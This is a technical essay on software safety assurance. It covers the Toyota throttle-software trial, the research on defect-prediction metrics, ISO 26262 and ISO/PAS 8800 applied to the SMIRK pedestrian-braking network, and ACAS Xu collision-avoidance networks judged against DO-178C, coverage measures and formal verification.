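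The plaintiffs' engineers tested what happens when Task X stops in a moving car. With cruise control set to 68 mph, the car passed 90 mph, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds. A separate monitoring chip could cut the power when the driver pressed or released the brake. But if the driver was already braking, even lightly, when the task stopped, the chip did nothing until she took her foot completely off the brake, which few people would do in a car that was speeding up.

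When the engineers stopped tasks one at a time, 15 of the 24 failures went undetected in at least one test. The watchdog, a timer that is supposed to restart the software when it stops working properly, caught only one. The engineers could not test every combination of running and stopped tasks, because there are 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million), and each task can stop in thousands of conditions.

The jury found for the plaintiffs. According to Barr's own account in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), it awarded $1.5 million in compensation for each victim and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard. Toyota settled before the jury could set punitive damages.

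### Did the structure cause the crash?

People have used the Toyota case to argue both that poor structure weakened the grounds for believing the software was safe and that poor structure caused the crash in Oklahoma.

The evidence for the first inference is strong. The independence argument that the National Research Council committee asked for would be very hard to make for this software, because any task could write to most of the data. NASA's engineers could not check all the shared variables in the time they had, even with the source code and Toyota's cooperation. They also relied on Toyota's information about the memory and the stack, some of which was wrong if Barr's figures are right.

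Philip Koopman, the plaintiffs' other software expert, thought that the number of global variables was enough by itself. Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a firm critical of Toyota, reports him as testifying that "five, ten, okay, fine. 10,000, no, we're done". That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The count shows that a reviewer would struggle to establish safety, but most of those variables may have been harmless. The placement of the fail-safes is better evidence, because Toyota needed to claim that they would catch a failure of Task X, which they cannot do if the same failure disables them. This objection holds even if Task X has never stopped in a customer's car.

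The second inference requires much more, because something had to corrupt that car's memory on that day, stop Task X with the throttle open, and go undetected by the monitoring chip. The road tests showed that the later steps could follow from memory corruption, but the engineers had introduced the corruption themselves. Barr acknowledged in his slides that he could not identify the specific defect with complete certainty, because restarting the car removes the evidence. He thought it more likely than not that Task X had stopped, partly by elimination. A car with a closed throttle should have stopped in a shorter distance, a witness described the driver as alert and braking, and inspectors found no mechanical fault or trapped floor mat. "More likely than not" is the usual standard in an American civil trial, so the jury could find for the plaintiffs without knowing which bit had flipped or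 why.

Poor structure also cannot explain why this car crashed and others did not. Other cars with the same software had the same 67 complex functions, and nearly all of those cars drove normally. A specific bug would not by itself explain the difference either. The order in a related federal case, *St. John v. Toyota Motor Sales, U.S.A., Inc* (2013), describes a later report in which Barr identified a bug that he believed could open the throttle significantly without the driver's input. That is evidence of what the software could do, but an investigator would still need some trace from the car showing that it happened.

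The complaint records don't settle whether the software was unsafe. The plaintiffs' side estimated, from published research on faults, that unintended acceleration would occur 26 to 52 times a year across Toyota's fleet. NHTSA received about 280 complaints of unintended acceleration in Toyotas a year, so events at the estimated rate could be among them unnoticed. NASA warned that voluntary reports do not give accurate rates, and that nobody can say how often the cause is a driver pressing the wrong pedal.

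An engineer who read the trial transcript soon after the verdict responded differently to the two inferences. In *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, Raftery (2013) thought Barr had made a very convincing case that the code was unsatisfactory. A few days later, Raftery found the skid-mark evidence very confusing, although it should have helped to establish the car's speed and the driver's use of the brakes.

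### Do structural measures predict defects?

Barr also argued that his measurements predicted bugs that nobody had yet found. Researchers have tested such claims since the early 1970s by comparing measures of code with records of defects.

Most early models for predicting defects relied on program size. One formula from 1971 was D = 4.86 + 0.018L, where D is the number of defects and L the number of lines of code, so a program of 1,000 lines should have about 23 defects. *A Critique of Software Defect Prediction Models* (Norman Fenton and Martin Neil, 1999) reviews this work and objects that models based on size and complexity leave out most of what produces and reveals defects, such as the difficulty of the problem, the skill of the programmers and the amount of testing. A module may have no recorded defects because it is excellent or because nobody has tested it properly.

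They also distinguished defects from failures. In data from IBM products, about a third of the defects were so obscure that each would cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of use. Two programs with equal numbers of defects can therefore differ greatly in reliability, and even a perfect prediction of defects would leave a regulator uncertain about accidents. In a companion paper, *Software metrics*, Fenton and Neil (1999) observed that decades of research had made little difference to industrial practice, which still depended on measures about 30 years old, notably lines of code and defect counts.

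A more damaging criticism is that the link between complexity and defects may disappear once researchers take size into account. A long function usually contains more decisions than a short one, which raises its cyclomatic complexity, and it also has more places to make a mistake. Complexity and defects will therefore rise together even if complexity does no harm. The following invented figures for 200 modules show how this works.

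| Modules | Simple ones with a fault | Complex ones with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 8 of 80 (10%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Long | 10 of 20 (50%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| All | 18 of 100 (18%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |

Among modules of similar length, complexity makes no difference to the risk of a fault. Complex modules have more than twice the risk in the bottom row only because most of them are long, and longer modules are more likely to contain a fault.

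*The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-Oriented Metrics* (Khaled El Emam and colleagues, 2001) found this pattern in a large telecommunications system written in C++, where modules are called classes. For each class, the researchers recorded a set of design measures, including coupling, and whether the class had contained a fault that caused a failure in the field. The expected measures were associated with faults, as in earlier studies, but after the researchers controlled for class size, none of the measures was. The study covers only one system, and failing to find an association does not prove that there is none, but the result casts doubt on every earlier study that ignored size.

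Defenders of the measures have made two main replies. William Evanco argued in a published comment (2003) that studies should not control for size. Designers often settle how classes will depend on one another before anyone writes the code, so a poor design may be the reason a class becomes long. Controlling for length would then hide part of the design's harm. If a tangled interface forces a programmer to write 300 extra lines, and those lines contain the bug, the interface helped cause the bug. The objection is sound as a point about causes, but it matters less to someone who only wants to predict faults in finished code, where the length is already known.

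The other reply is that cyclomatic complexity and length overlap less than critics suppose. Davy Landman and colleagues (2016) compared the two in 17.6 million Java methods and 6.3 million C functions, and found only a moderate linear correlation, because long functions vary widely in complexity. They concluded that cyclomatic complexity is not redundant, which means it can carry information that length does not. They did not test whether that information predicts defects.

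A module's change history may be a better guide than either. *Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History* (Graves, Karr and colleagues, 1998) analysed the change records of a very large, long-lived software system. The number of times programmers had changed a module predicted its faults better than its length did. The most successful model added up contributions from all past changes, giving the most weight to large and recent ones.

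The evidence linking defects to coupling is somewhat stronger than the evidence linking them to complexity. Alan MacCormack and Daniel Sturtevant (2016) studied two systems of similar size but very different structure. They counted indirect dependences as well as direct ones, because if file A uses B and B uses C, a change to C can affect A. In both systems, programmers spent significantly more effort fixing defects in the tightly coupled central files than in files at the edges. In an earlier thesis on a single software firm, Sturtevant estimated that differences in architectural complexity could account for a threefold difference in defect density. Both studies are observational, so coupling may not be the cause. The central files may do the hardest work, and programmers may change them most often. Research on change history suggests that frequent changes would produce more faults anyway.

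These results weaken the case for using structural measures to predict faults more than they weaken the structural argument. El Emam and colleagues tested whether well-structured classes had fewer faults, not whether a reviewer could establish that a class was safe, as an assurance case requires. Splitting Toyota's 740-line function into ten shorter ones would improve its score on structural measures, but the code would still do the same work. If faults depend mostly on the total amount of code, the split might not prevent many of them, though it could make the remaining ones easier to find.

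### Measures made for hand-written code

Engineers' limits on code measures, such as 10 or 50 for cyclomatic complexity, come from experience with programs that people wrote and others had to read. Even for those programs, the measures are indirect evidence of safety. Applying them to trained weights adds another uncertain step, because the studies that connect the measures to defects did not include neural networks.

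The first difficulty is deciding what to count as a defect in a neural network. Programmers can usually trace a bug to particular lines of code, correct them and record the correction, and the researchers got their defect data from such records. When a network fails to recognise a pedestrian, the defect may not lie in any small group of weights. Change history is also hard to use, because retraining a network can alter every weight at once, which would give all its layers the same record of changes. Before a regulator could set a limit on some measure of a network's structure, someone would have to compare that measure with failures in many networks, controlling for the networks' size.

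The objection to Task X would apply more easily to systems with learned components, because an assessor doesn't need a measure of what is inside a network to ask whether one fault would disable both the network and its fail-safe.

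## A pedestrian-braking system: car software rules applied to a neural network

Toyota's throttle software had no learned component, so a reviewer could at least read all of it. A system that brakes for pedestrians usually has one, because nobody has managed to write a complete set of rules for recognizing a person in a camera image. A group of Swedish companies and researchers built SMIRK, a braking system of this kind, to run in a driving simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its safety case, code and training images. They believe it is the first complete and open safety case for a learned component in a driver-assistance system. Because this material is public, other engineers can apply the car industry's main software rules to SMIRK part by part, although its builders mostly followed newer guidance.

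### ISO 26262 and its risk grades

Those rules are in Part 6 of ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. A developer lists the hazards that a malfunction could cause and gives each an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. The level depends on how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in situations where the malfunction could cause harm, and whether the driver could still prevent it. Software inherits the level of the hazard it could cause.

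The grade determines how rigorous the developer needs to be. Part 6 lists methods and marks each one as highly recommended, recommended or neither at each grade. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, give error handling as an example. At ASIL C, the only highly recommended mechanism is graceful degradation, falling back to a reduced service when something fails. At ASIL D, the standard also highly recommends independent parallel redundancy, where a second component does the same job separately.

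Seven of the methods concern architectural design, including a hierarchical structure of components, restricted size and complexity of each component, restricted interfaces, high cohesion and low coupling. Part 6 specifies these principles, whereas under the Common Criteria the developer names a standard for good structure. Ten more methods govern the code inside each unit, the smallest piece that engineers design separately. They include a ban on recursion and a rule to avoid global variables "or else justify their usage". Toyota's program used recursion and had thousands of global variables.

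The standard relies on these methods instead of a measured failure rate. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) describe the standard's underlying principle as the belief that enough rigour in development reduces the risk from software failure to an acceptable level.

### Which methods transfer to machine learning

Salay and colleagues examined 75 methods in Part 6, of which 34 apply to units and the rest to the architecture. They assumed that programmers would write the architecture and that only units would be learned, so they asked which of the 34 would work on a trained model. About 40 percent, or roughly 14, did not apply at all. For instance, the rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no equivalent in a neural network.

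Many of the other methods transfer unchanged because they don't depend on how the unit works inside. For example, a tester can try values at the edge of the permitted range. Fault injection also transfers, since a tester can break connections in a network or alter its weights at random. Some methods would need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which reviewers follow a program's logic step by step. Most of the highly recommended methods that transfer directly belong to the lower risk grades, so they help least at the highest grades.

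Salay and Czarnecki later counted 83 methods. The difference is probably the eight coding guidelines in their list, since the remaining categories add up to 75. They also calculated how much verification and testing would survive if a component had no complete specification, or if nobody could interpret its implementation. Verification here means checking a design or its code by review or analysis. For each ASIL grade a, the score is

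S(a) = Σ C(m) × R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

where C(m) is 1 if method m still works and 0 if it does not, and R(m, a) is 2 for a highly recommended method and 1 for a recommended one. Suppose a grade has two highly recommended methods and one recommended method, and one of the highly recommended ones stops working. The score is then (2 + 1) / 5 = 0.6. Averaged over the four grades, their results were:

| Condition | Verification | Testing |
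|---|---|---|
| No specification, interpretable implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification, uninterpretable implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

A pedestrian detector lacks a complete specification and is hard to interpret, so its scores can be no higher than the lower figure in each column, 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing. The scores weight methods by how strongly the standard recommends them, which may differ from how many faults they find. Losing three quarters of the verification score therefore does not necessarily mean losing three quarters of the protection.

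Salay and colleagues suggested that the standard should state the purpose of each method, so that a developer could achieve it in another way. For example, the rule on variable names exists to prevent confusion that could hide a bug, so the standard could instead ask for any accepted way of making an implementation clearer. The change would also help programmers who use functional or logic languages, because Part 6 assumes code written as a sequence of commands.

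Salay and Czarnecki went further and drafted new requirements. One is a decision gate that allows a developer to use machine learning only if she cannot acceptably program the function. Another, closer to a structural justification, requires her to choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job and to justify any less interpretable choice in the safety case. One candidate for detecting pedestrians is a deformable part model, which represents a body as connected parts in a form that people can inspect, although it still learns partly from examples.

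### The case against learning the whole system

Salay and colleagues also considered an end-to-end system, in which one jointly trained network maps sensor input to a planned path or control commands. Their example network produced steering commands from raw sensor data, without separate components for lane detection or path planning.

They argued that this design removes the benefits of a hierarchy. Engineers can review a system one component at a time, or combine formal results about its components, only if those components can be developed separately, and an end-to-end network has no such components. Its layers could perform a different function after different training, so Salay and colleagues call them a "generic execution layer".

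A researcher might still find groups of units with distinct functions inside the trained network. Salay and colleagues argued that such structure emerges during training and could change arbitrarily if the developer retrained the network on slightly different examples. This is a serious problem for reusing a safety assessment after retraining, but a weaker objection to assessing one fixed version. If a car maker sells a network with frozen weights, an assessor could in principle examine whatever structure those weights have.

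They recommended that ISO 26262 allow machine learning only at the level of components. They acknowledged that this restriction might not be enough, because the same problems return if one learned component is too complex. Part 6 guards against oversized components with its rules on size and cohesion, but those rules are difficult to apply to a component whose workings the assessor cannot see.

### How SMIRK decides to brake

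SMIRK keeps its learned parts inside a programmed architecture, as Salay and colleagues recommend. It has five pieces of ordinary code and two trained networks, and it takes input from a radar and a forward-facing camera. A decision to brake goes through these steps:

1. The radar detects an object, and code calculates the time to collision. An object 45 metres away that the car is approaching at 15 metres per second gives three seconds.
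2. If the time is below four seconds, code sends the latest camera image to the detector, a network that draws a box around anything it classes as a pedestrian.
3. If the detector reports a pedestrian, a second network checks whether that part of the image resembles the training images.
4. A set of written rules rejects impossible results, such as a pedestrian flying through the air.
5. If the combined confidence is high enough, SMIRK applies the brakes at full power.

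The detector is YOLOv5s, an open-source network with 191 layers and about 7.5 million weights. Borg and colleagues used its layout unchanged and trained the weights from scratch. The network that checks for unfamiliar input is an autoencoder, which learns to compress an image and rebuild it. It does this well only for images that resemble its training images, so SMIRK rejects an object when the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image is above 0.004.

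This check is a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks a system in operation and can override it. This one can only stop SMIRK from braking. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the image never reaches the autoencoder, and the driver has to brake. Both networks also learned from the same images, so a gap in those images could affect both. An assessor can identify these limits from the architecture, without inspecting the networks' weights.

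Under Salay and Czarnecki's decision gate, the developers would have to explain why SMIRK needs a network at all, since the radar already finds objects without one and SMIRK could brake for every object on a collision course. They would answer that unnecessary braking can also kill, and that the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. They call this hazard ghost braking, which includes braking for a traffic cone or an animal. They expected other systems in the car to deal with large animals.

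SMIRK is meant for very limited conditions. The simulated car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural single-lane road with clear markings, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. Pedestrians must be upright, so a person sitting or lying on the road is outside its scope.

### Structure, data and tests in the safety case

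A detector that misses a pedestrian may be running exactly as its developers built it, so the miss is not necessarily a malfunction in the sense of ISO 26262. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that come from a system's intended function. Borg and colleagues used it to derive SMIRK's safety requirements. For the learned component they followed AMLAS, a University of York method described in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). The method provides a development process and argument patterns that a developer can fill in with evidence. It has six stages and requires 34 documents and other artefacts.

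| AMLAS stage | What Borg and colleagues claim | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The pedestrian recogniser meets the safety requirements assigned to it | System description and operating conditions |
| 2. Requirements | The recogniser's requirements follow from the system's | Hazard analysis and a formal inspection |
| 3. Data | The images are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | Data requirements, statistics and code reviews |
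| 4. Learning | The type of network and its settings are suitable | Development log and internal tests |
| 5. Verification | The trained network meets its requirements | Tests by separate engineers on new images |
| 6. Deployment | The requirements still hold inside the whole system | Simulated driving and the check for unfamiliar input |

Structure matters most in the first and last stages, where the case describes how the components fit together and relies on the check to catch bad input. The fourth stage also includes a structural claim, that the type of network is appropriate. Borg and colleagues chose YOLOv5s because, in its maker's published experiments, it had the best balance of speed and accuracy among several versions of the same design. That is a good engineering reason, but it wouldn't satisfy the duty Salay and Czarnecki propose, because it doesn't compare the network with a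 more interpretable type of model.

The data argument is much more detailed, with 20 requirements and a table linking them to the safety requirements they support. For example, the images must show pedestrians at distances from 10 to 100 metres, and the box marking a pedestrian's true position may be at most 10 percent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. Half of the simulated people are adult men, partly because adult men account for 57 percent of pedestrian deaths in Sweden. AMLAS warns that good data cannot guarantee a safe model.

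Developers have to judge from test results whether the trained network is good enough. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out that safety requirements under AMLAS always concern a model's performance and robustness. Both are properties of the model's behaviour, so a developer can complete the method without explaining what any layer does.

### What the tests found

Borg and colleagues trained the detector on three simulated people and a few images of a cylinder, as an example of a non-human object. Engineers who had not helped to develop the network then tested it on 208,884 images. These showed a woman in business clothes, a child, a male construction worker, cubes and pyramids, none of which had appeared in training. The overlap between the detector's box and the true box had to be at least half of the total area the two boxes covered.

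| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians recognised within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with at least two misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector makes too many false detections without the check. Adding the check brings SMIRK within all four limits, and the engineers concluded that it met every requirement. But the limit in the last row is looser than the original requirement, under which 99 percent of sequences must have no more than one miss. SMIRK with the check achieves 97.7 percent, so neither version passes all four tests under the original requirements.

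The check also adds 2,762 missed detections of pedestrians, all within 50 metres, while removing only 307 false detections within 80 metres. About half of the detector's original 330 false detections were children whose bounding boxes were badly placed, and braking for them would have been right.

In the published results by group, most of the additional misses are images of the construction worker (2,546, compared with 203 of the child and 13 of the woman). Each figure went through the same simulated scenarios and appears in about 29,000 images within 50 metres, so SMIRK misses the worker in about 9 percent of his. SMIRK still meets the 7 percent limit because it applies to all pedestrians together, but another requirement is that SMIRK must identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. Borg and colleagues treated children as the most troublesome group and found that SMIRK missed only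 0.81 percent of their images within 50 metres.

A single wrong rejection can matter because once SMIRK rejects an object as an anomaly, it keeps treating it as one. In the simulated driving tests, though, SMIRK braked for the construction worker in all four scenarios that included him. The tests included 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred together at least once. SMIRK avoided a collision in 23 of them. In one of the other two, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car had barely slowed when it hit her. In the other, SMIRK slowed the car from 11 to about 3 metres per second before the collision. SMIRK did not brake for any of the simple shapes.

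Part 6 is stricter than it appears from these percentages. Salay and Czarnecki interpret it to mean that every failed test is serious, at every ASIL grade, because engineers can remove any known error from ordinary software. On that reading, the developers would have to assess each of the 2,972 misses within 80 metres, but they could not correct them one by one as they would lines of code.

Borg and colleagues say that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The simulated images contained only what a programmer had put in them, so the network saw very few examples of things that are not pedestrians. It could not tell people from simple shapes until it was trained on images of cylinders. Every simulated person had the same radar signature, and all the shapes shared another, which may have affected the driving tests. The check was unreliable for objects closer than 10 metres, so the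 developers switched it off at that range.

The industrial partners were reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, so Borg and colleagues removed most of the record of who had contributed what. They accept that this weakens the study's validity. The problem would be worse in a real safety case, because a regulator would want to know who was responsible for each claim.

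### The architectural principles, part by part

Salay and colleagues assumed that programmers would write the architecture, so they did not score the architectural principles against a trained network. The marks below are judgements based on SMIRK's published design.

| Principle | Surrounding code | Detector layout | Detector weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical structure | Applies: the components have separate jobs | In name only: blocks of layers have broad roles, but training decides what each layer does | No meaning: a list of numbers has no levels of responsibility |
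| Restricted size and complexity | Applies: a reviewer can read each component | In name only: engineers can count 191 layers, but have no limit tied to understanding | In name only: a limit could cap the number, but 7.5 million is far too many to review |
| Restricted interfaces | Applies: components exchange images, verdicts and brake signals | Applies at the detector's edge; in name only between layers | No meaning: a single weight has no interface |
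| High cohesion | Applies: each component has a stated purpose | In name only: the detector has one task, but nobody assigned tasks to single layers | No meaning: nobody knows which weights serve which task |
| Low coupling | Applies: engineers can trace the dependences | In name only: layers pass on lists of numbers, but each depends on what the others learned | No meaning: there are no agreed modules to compare |

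The marks in the layout column are the most open to dispute. YOLOv5s has a backbone that extracts features from the image, a neck that helps it detect objects of different sizes, and a head that produces the boxes. Engineers designed this division and can explain it, but their explanation would apply equally well to a network that had learned to ignore construction workers, because the same three blocks can detect other kinds of object after different training.

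The principles do not cover the training data or the task specification, although both matter a great deal in SMIRK. Its developers required it to recognise pedestrians, but in practice the eight human figures in the simulator determine what counts as a pedestrian. Training on only three of those figures may have affected how SMIRK treats the construction worker more than anything in its code did.

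### ISO/PAS 8800 and the choice of architecture

ISO has since published guidance for car systems of this kind, ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles*, 2024). It appeared in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which has less standing than a full international standard. It covers machine learning in general but not the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks.

A developer uses ISO/PAS 8800 together with the older standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study on estimating a battery's charge, first identifies which parts of the system remain under ISO 26262, and places the AI system and its models under ISO/PAS 8800. In SMIRK, the code that calculates the time to collision would probably stay under Part 6 of ISO 26262, while the detector and the autoencoder would move to ISO/PAS 8800.

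The specification makes the choice of architecture a separate step. In ISO's draft of August 2024, Clause 10 covers the selection of AI technologies, along with architectural and development measures. It has general requirements, a section on designing or refining the architecture and the development process, examples of measures, and a list of the documents a developer has to produce, called work products. SMIRK's developers would therefore need to record their choice of YOLOv5s as a safety decision. The specification does not go into the details of neural networks, so it probably sets no limit on layers or weights that an assessor could use to judge the choice.

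*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes ISO/PAS 8800 as moving the focus of safety work from the implementation to the data and tools. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers should derive a system's AI safety requirements from sources such as its function, the range of inputs it will receive, safety analyses, and weaknesses found in operation.

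In mid-2026, ISO still listed the first edition of the specification as current. The Swedish edition, SIS's *Road vehicles* (2025), has an identical text. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), which examines the use of large language models in vehicles, concludes that the specification's solutions are incomplete for these models, partly because the specification has only a few short sections on aligning a model with human values.

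Another gap is between acceptable risk and the test limits. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, which has not happened for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions. SMIRK is a much simpler system, but Borg and colleagues did not derive its 93 percent limit from an acceptable number of injuries either. They took it from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance and checked that it was workable in their simulator.

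## ACAS Xu: a collision-avoidance table replaced by neural networks

ACAS Xu tells a drone which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its engineers already had a table with an answer for each of 120 million situations, and they turned to neural networks only because the table was too big for the computers on many aircraft. Having the table made their task easier than that of SMIRK's developers, who could not write down what a pedestrian looks like and so had to judge their network by its results on a sample of images.

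### From one table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu is the drone version of ACAS X, a family of systems meant to improve on the collision-avoidance equipment that all large airliners carry. Its logic for horizontal manoeuvres takes seven inputs. Five describe the encounter as seen from above: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The other two are the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the system's last advisory. The output is one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

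Engineers described encounters as a decision problem with probabilities and penalties, and a computer calculated a score for each of the five advisories in every situation, so nobody wrote rules for choosing among them. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the full table of scores takes up hundreds of gigabytes. A version 180 times smaller still has 600 million scores and needs more than 2 GB, while older certified avionics could probably hold 120 MB. Modern hardware could hold the whole table, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive.

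The table's 600 million scores are like a network's weights in that no engineer chose them one at a time and nobody could read them all. But each score has a meaning that anyone can look up, such as how good a weak left turn is when the intruder is 10,000 feet away and directly ahead.

Julian et al. first trained a single network, with about 600,000 weights occupying 2.4 MB, to reproduce the table's scores. With an ordinary squared-error loss, a network reproduced only 72 to 74 percent of the table's turning advisories, because the best two scores are often close and a small error can swap them. A loss that penalised such swaps more heavily raised this to between 90 and 94 percent. Across the whole table, the network's best advisory differed from the table's in 2.02 percent of situations, about 2.4 million.

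The single network took 50 times as long to run as a table lookup, so the researchers split the job among 45 small networks, one for each combination of the last advisory and the time until loss of vertical separation. Each had six hidden layers of 45 units. Most later studies use a version with 50 units in each layer, for a total of 300 units and 13,305 weights per network.

They then simulated 10 million encounters with the table and with successive versions of the 45 networks.

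| Version | Near mid-air collisions | Encounters with a reversed turn |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 1,472 | 2.70% |
| First set of networks | 1,846 | 4.75% |
| Penalty moved into ordinary code | 1,564 | 4.35% |
| Training adapted to later adjustments | 1,451 | 3.14% |

Both improvements came from looking at how the networks fitted with the surrounding code. The table included a penalty to stop the system from ending an alert too early, which made the scores jump sharply at the edge of a band of situations. The networks copied this jump badly because a network's output changes continuously. The penalty was a simple rule, so the researchers removed it from the training data and used ordinary code to apply it to the networks' output.

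The other problem was a hidden dependence on the gaps between scores. Designers tune ACAS Xu with code that adjusts the scores before the system picks the best one. The special loss had widened the gap between the best score and the next, so the same adjustments no longer changed the choice as intended. A reviewer who read only the interface would have missed this, because five scores still went in and out.

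The final networks had 21 fewer near-collisions than the table in 10 million simulated encounters, a difference that may be due to chance. They also gave more reversals. Overall, they did about as well as the table at a thousandth of its size, but the simulations cannot rule out a bad advisory in a situation that falls between the simulated ones.

### Tracing code to requirements under DO-178C

DO-178C, published in 2011, is the main standard for software on aircraft. It grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure would have no effect on safety. At the stricter levels, a developer writes high-level requirements and refines them into low-level ones, which must be detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. Every piece of code must trace back to a requirement. Code that doesn't may mean that a requirement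 is missing or that the program does something nobody asked for.

The tests also come from the requirements. After running them, engineers measure structural coverage, the share of the program's internal elements that the tests exercised. At level C the tests must run every statement. At level B they must also produce both outcomes of every decision. At level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For "if near and closing", this requires a test where both conditions are true, one where only "near" is false, and one where only "closing" is false. If the tests leave some code unexercised, the developer must find out whether a test or a requirement is missing, or whether the code should not be there.

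A network passes the statement test almost automatically, since practically any encounter runs every line of its few loops.

Traceability is harder. Suppose one requirement is that the system must advise a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Any weight in the relevant network can affect all five scores in many encounters, including ones where the intruder comes from the right. Julian and colleagues saw this when they tried to speed up their large network by deleting its smallest weights. Deleting 60 percent of the connections doubled the error rate, and the changed advisories were scattered across the range of encounters rather than confined to those covered by a particular requirement.

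*ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), a set of slides by the committee writing a standard for machine learning in aviation, places the break between the functional requirements and the low-level design that the machine produces. The later step, from weights to the code that runs them, causes little trouble because a programmer can implement 13,305 given numbers exactly.

DO-178C doesn't specify how large a traceable piece must be, so a developer could trace the whole network to the single requirement "reproduce the table". This would satisfy the letter of the rule but defeat its purpose, because a network that reproduced the table and did something unwanted between its entries would trace to the same requirement.

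### Neuron coverage and a network with two units

Researchers have tried to define structural coverage for neural networks. *DeepXplore* (2017), by Kexin Pei and colleagues, introduced the best-known measure, neuron coverage, which is the share of a network's units whose output exceeds some threshold in at least one test. Pei and colleagues showed that a handful of images could run all of a network's code while leaving most of its units inactive, so neuron coverage at least distinguishes test sets that score the same on ordinary coverage. Others proposed stricter versions, including one modelled on the level A rule in DO-178C.

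A very small network shows how little high coverage can guarantee. Write ReLU(z) for the larger of z and 0, the usual step that replaces negative totals with zero, and take a network with one input and two such units:

y = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1)

The requirement is that y must be at least −1 for every x from −5 to 5.

| x | First unit | Second unit | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 (off) | 0 (off) | 0 |
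| 0.5 | 0.5 (on) | 0 (off) | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 (on) | 1 (on) | 0 |
| 5 | 5 (on) | 4 (on) | −3 |

Together, the tests x = −1 and x = 2 cover each unit both on and off, and y is 0 in both tests. Adding the test x = 0.5 covers every combination of states that can occur, since the second unit is never on while the first is off. The network still breaks the requirement for every x above 3.

A finer measure could require the tests to spread the second unit's output over its whole range, from 0 to 4. One test would then use an x between 4 and 5 and find the fault. But an ACAS Xu network has five inputs and 300 units, and tests can spread each unit's output over its range while missing most combinations of outputs.

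Experiments on image classifiers have not supported neuron coverage either. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Zenan Li and colleagues, 2019) compared sets of natural images and found no strong correlation between a set's coverage and the number of its images that the network misclassified. Earlier studies had reported that high-coverage tests find many errors. Li and colleagues thought this was probably because those studies had searched for adversarial inputs, which are altered slightly to cause a mistake and can be found almost everywhere, whatever the coverage.

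Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues, in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), tested more directly whether higher coverage improves test sets. They modified existing programs that generate adversarial images by adding a term that rewards activating more of the network. Test sets with higher coverage found fewer errors, contained images that looked less natural, and produced mistakes biased towards particular classes. Zhou Yang and colleagues (2022) replicated a similar study with a larger model and sharper images. They confirmed that methods guided by coverage exposed fewer errors than methods that follow the network's gradients, the rates of change that training also uses.

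These studies examined whether coverage finds errors, but coverage has a slightly different purpose in DO-178C. When tests leave a piece of code uncovered, an engineer can read it and decide whether it belongs. A neural network unit that no test activates might also be a sign of unintended behaviour, but because the unit traces to no requirement, the engineer cannot tell whether to write another test or delete the unit.

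### Proving properties with Reluplex

In formal verification, an engineer specifies a range of inputs and a condition on the output, rather than choosing test inputs. A program then either proves that the condition holds for every input in that range or produces an input that breaks it. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to the ACAS Xu networks. Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

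The two-unit network illustrates their method. If the units output a and b, then y = a − 2b, and the search is for an input that makes y less than −1. Since a cannot be negative, b must be more than 0.5. The second unit is therefore on and x is more than 1.5, so the first unit is on too. With both units on, y = x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x, which is below −1 whenever x is above 3. The search ends with a counterexample such as x = 4, where y = −2. If the requirement had applied only up to x = 3, the search would have ended with a proof.

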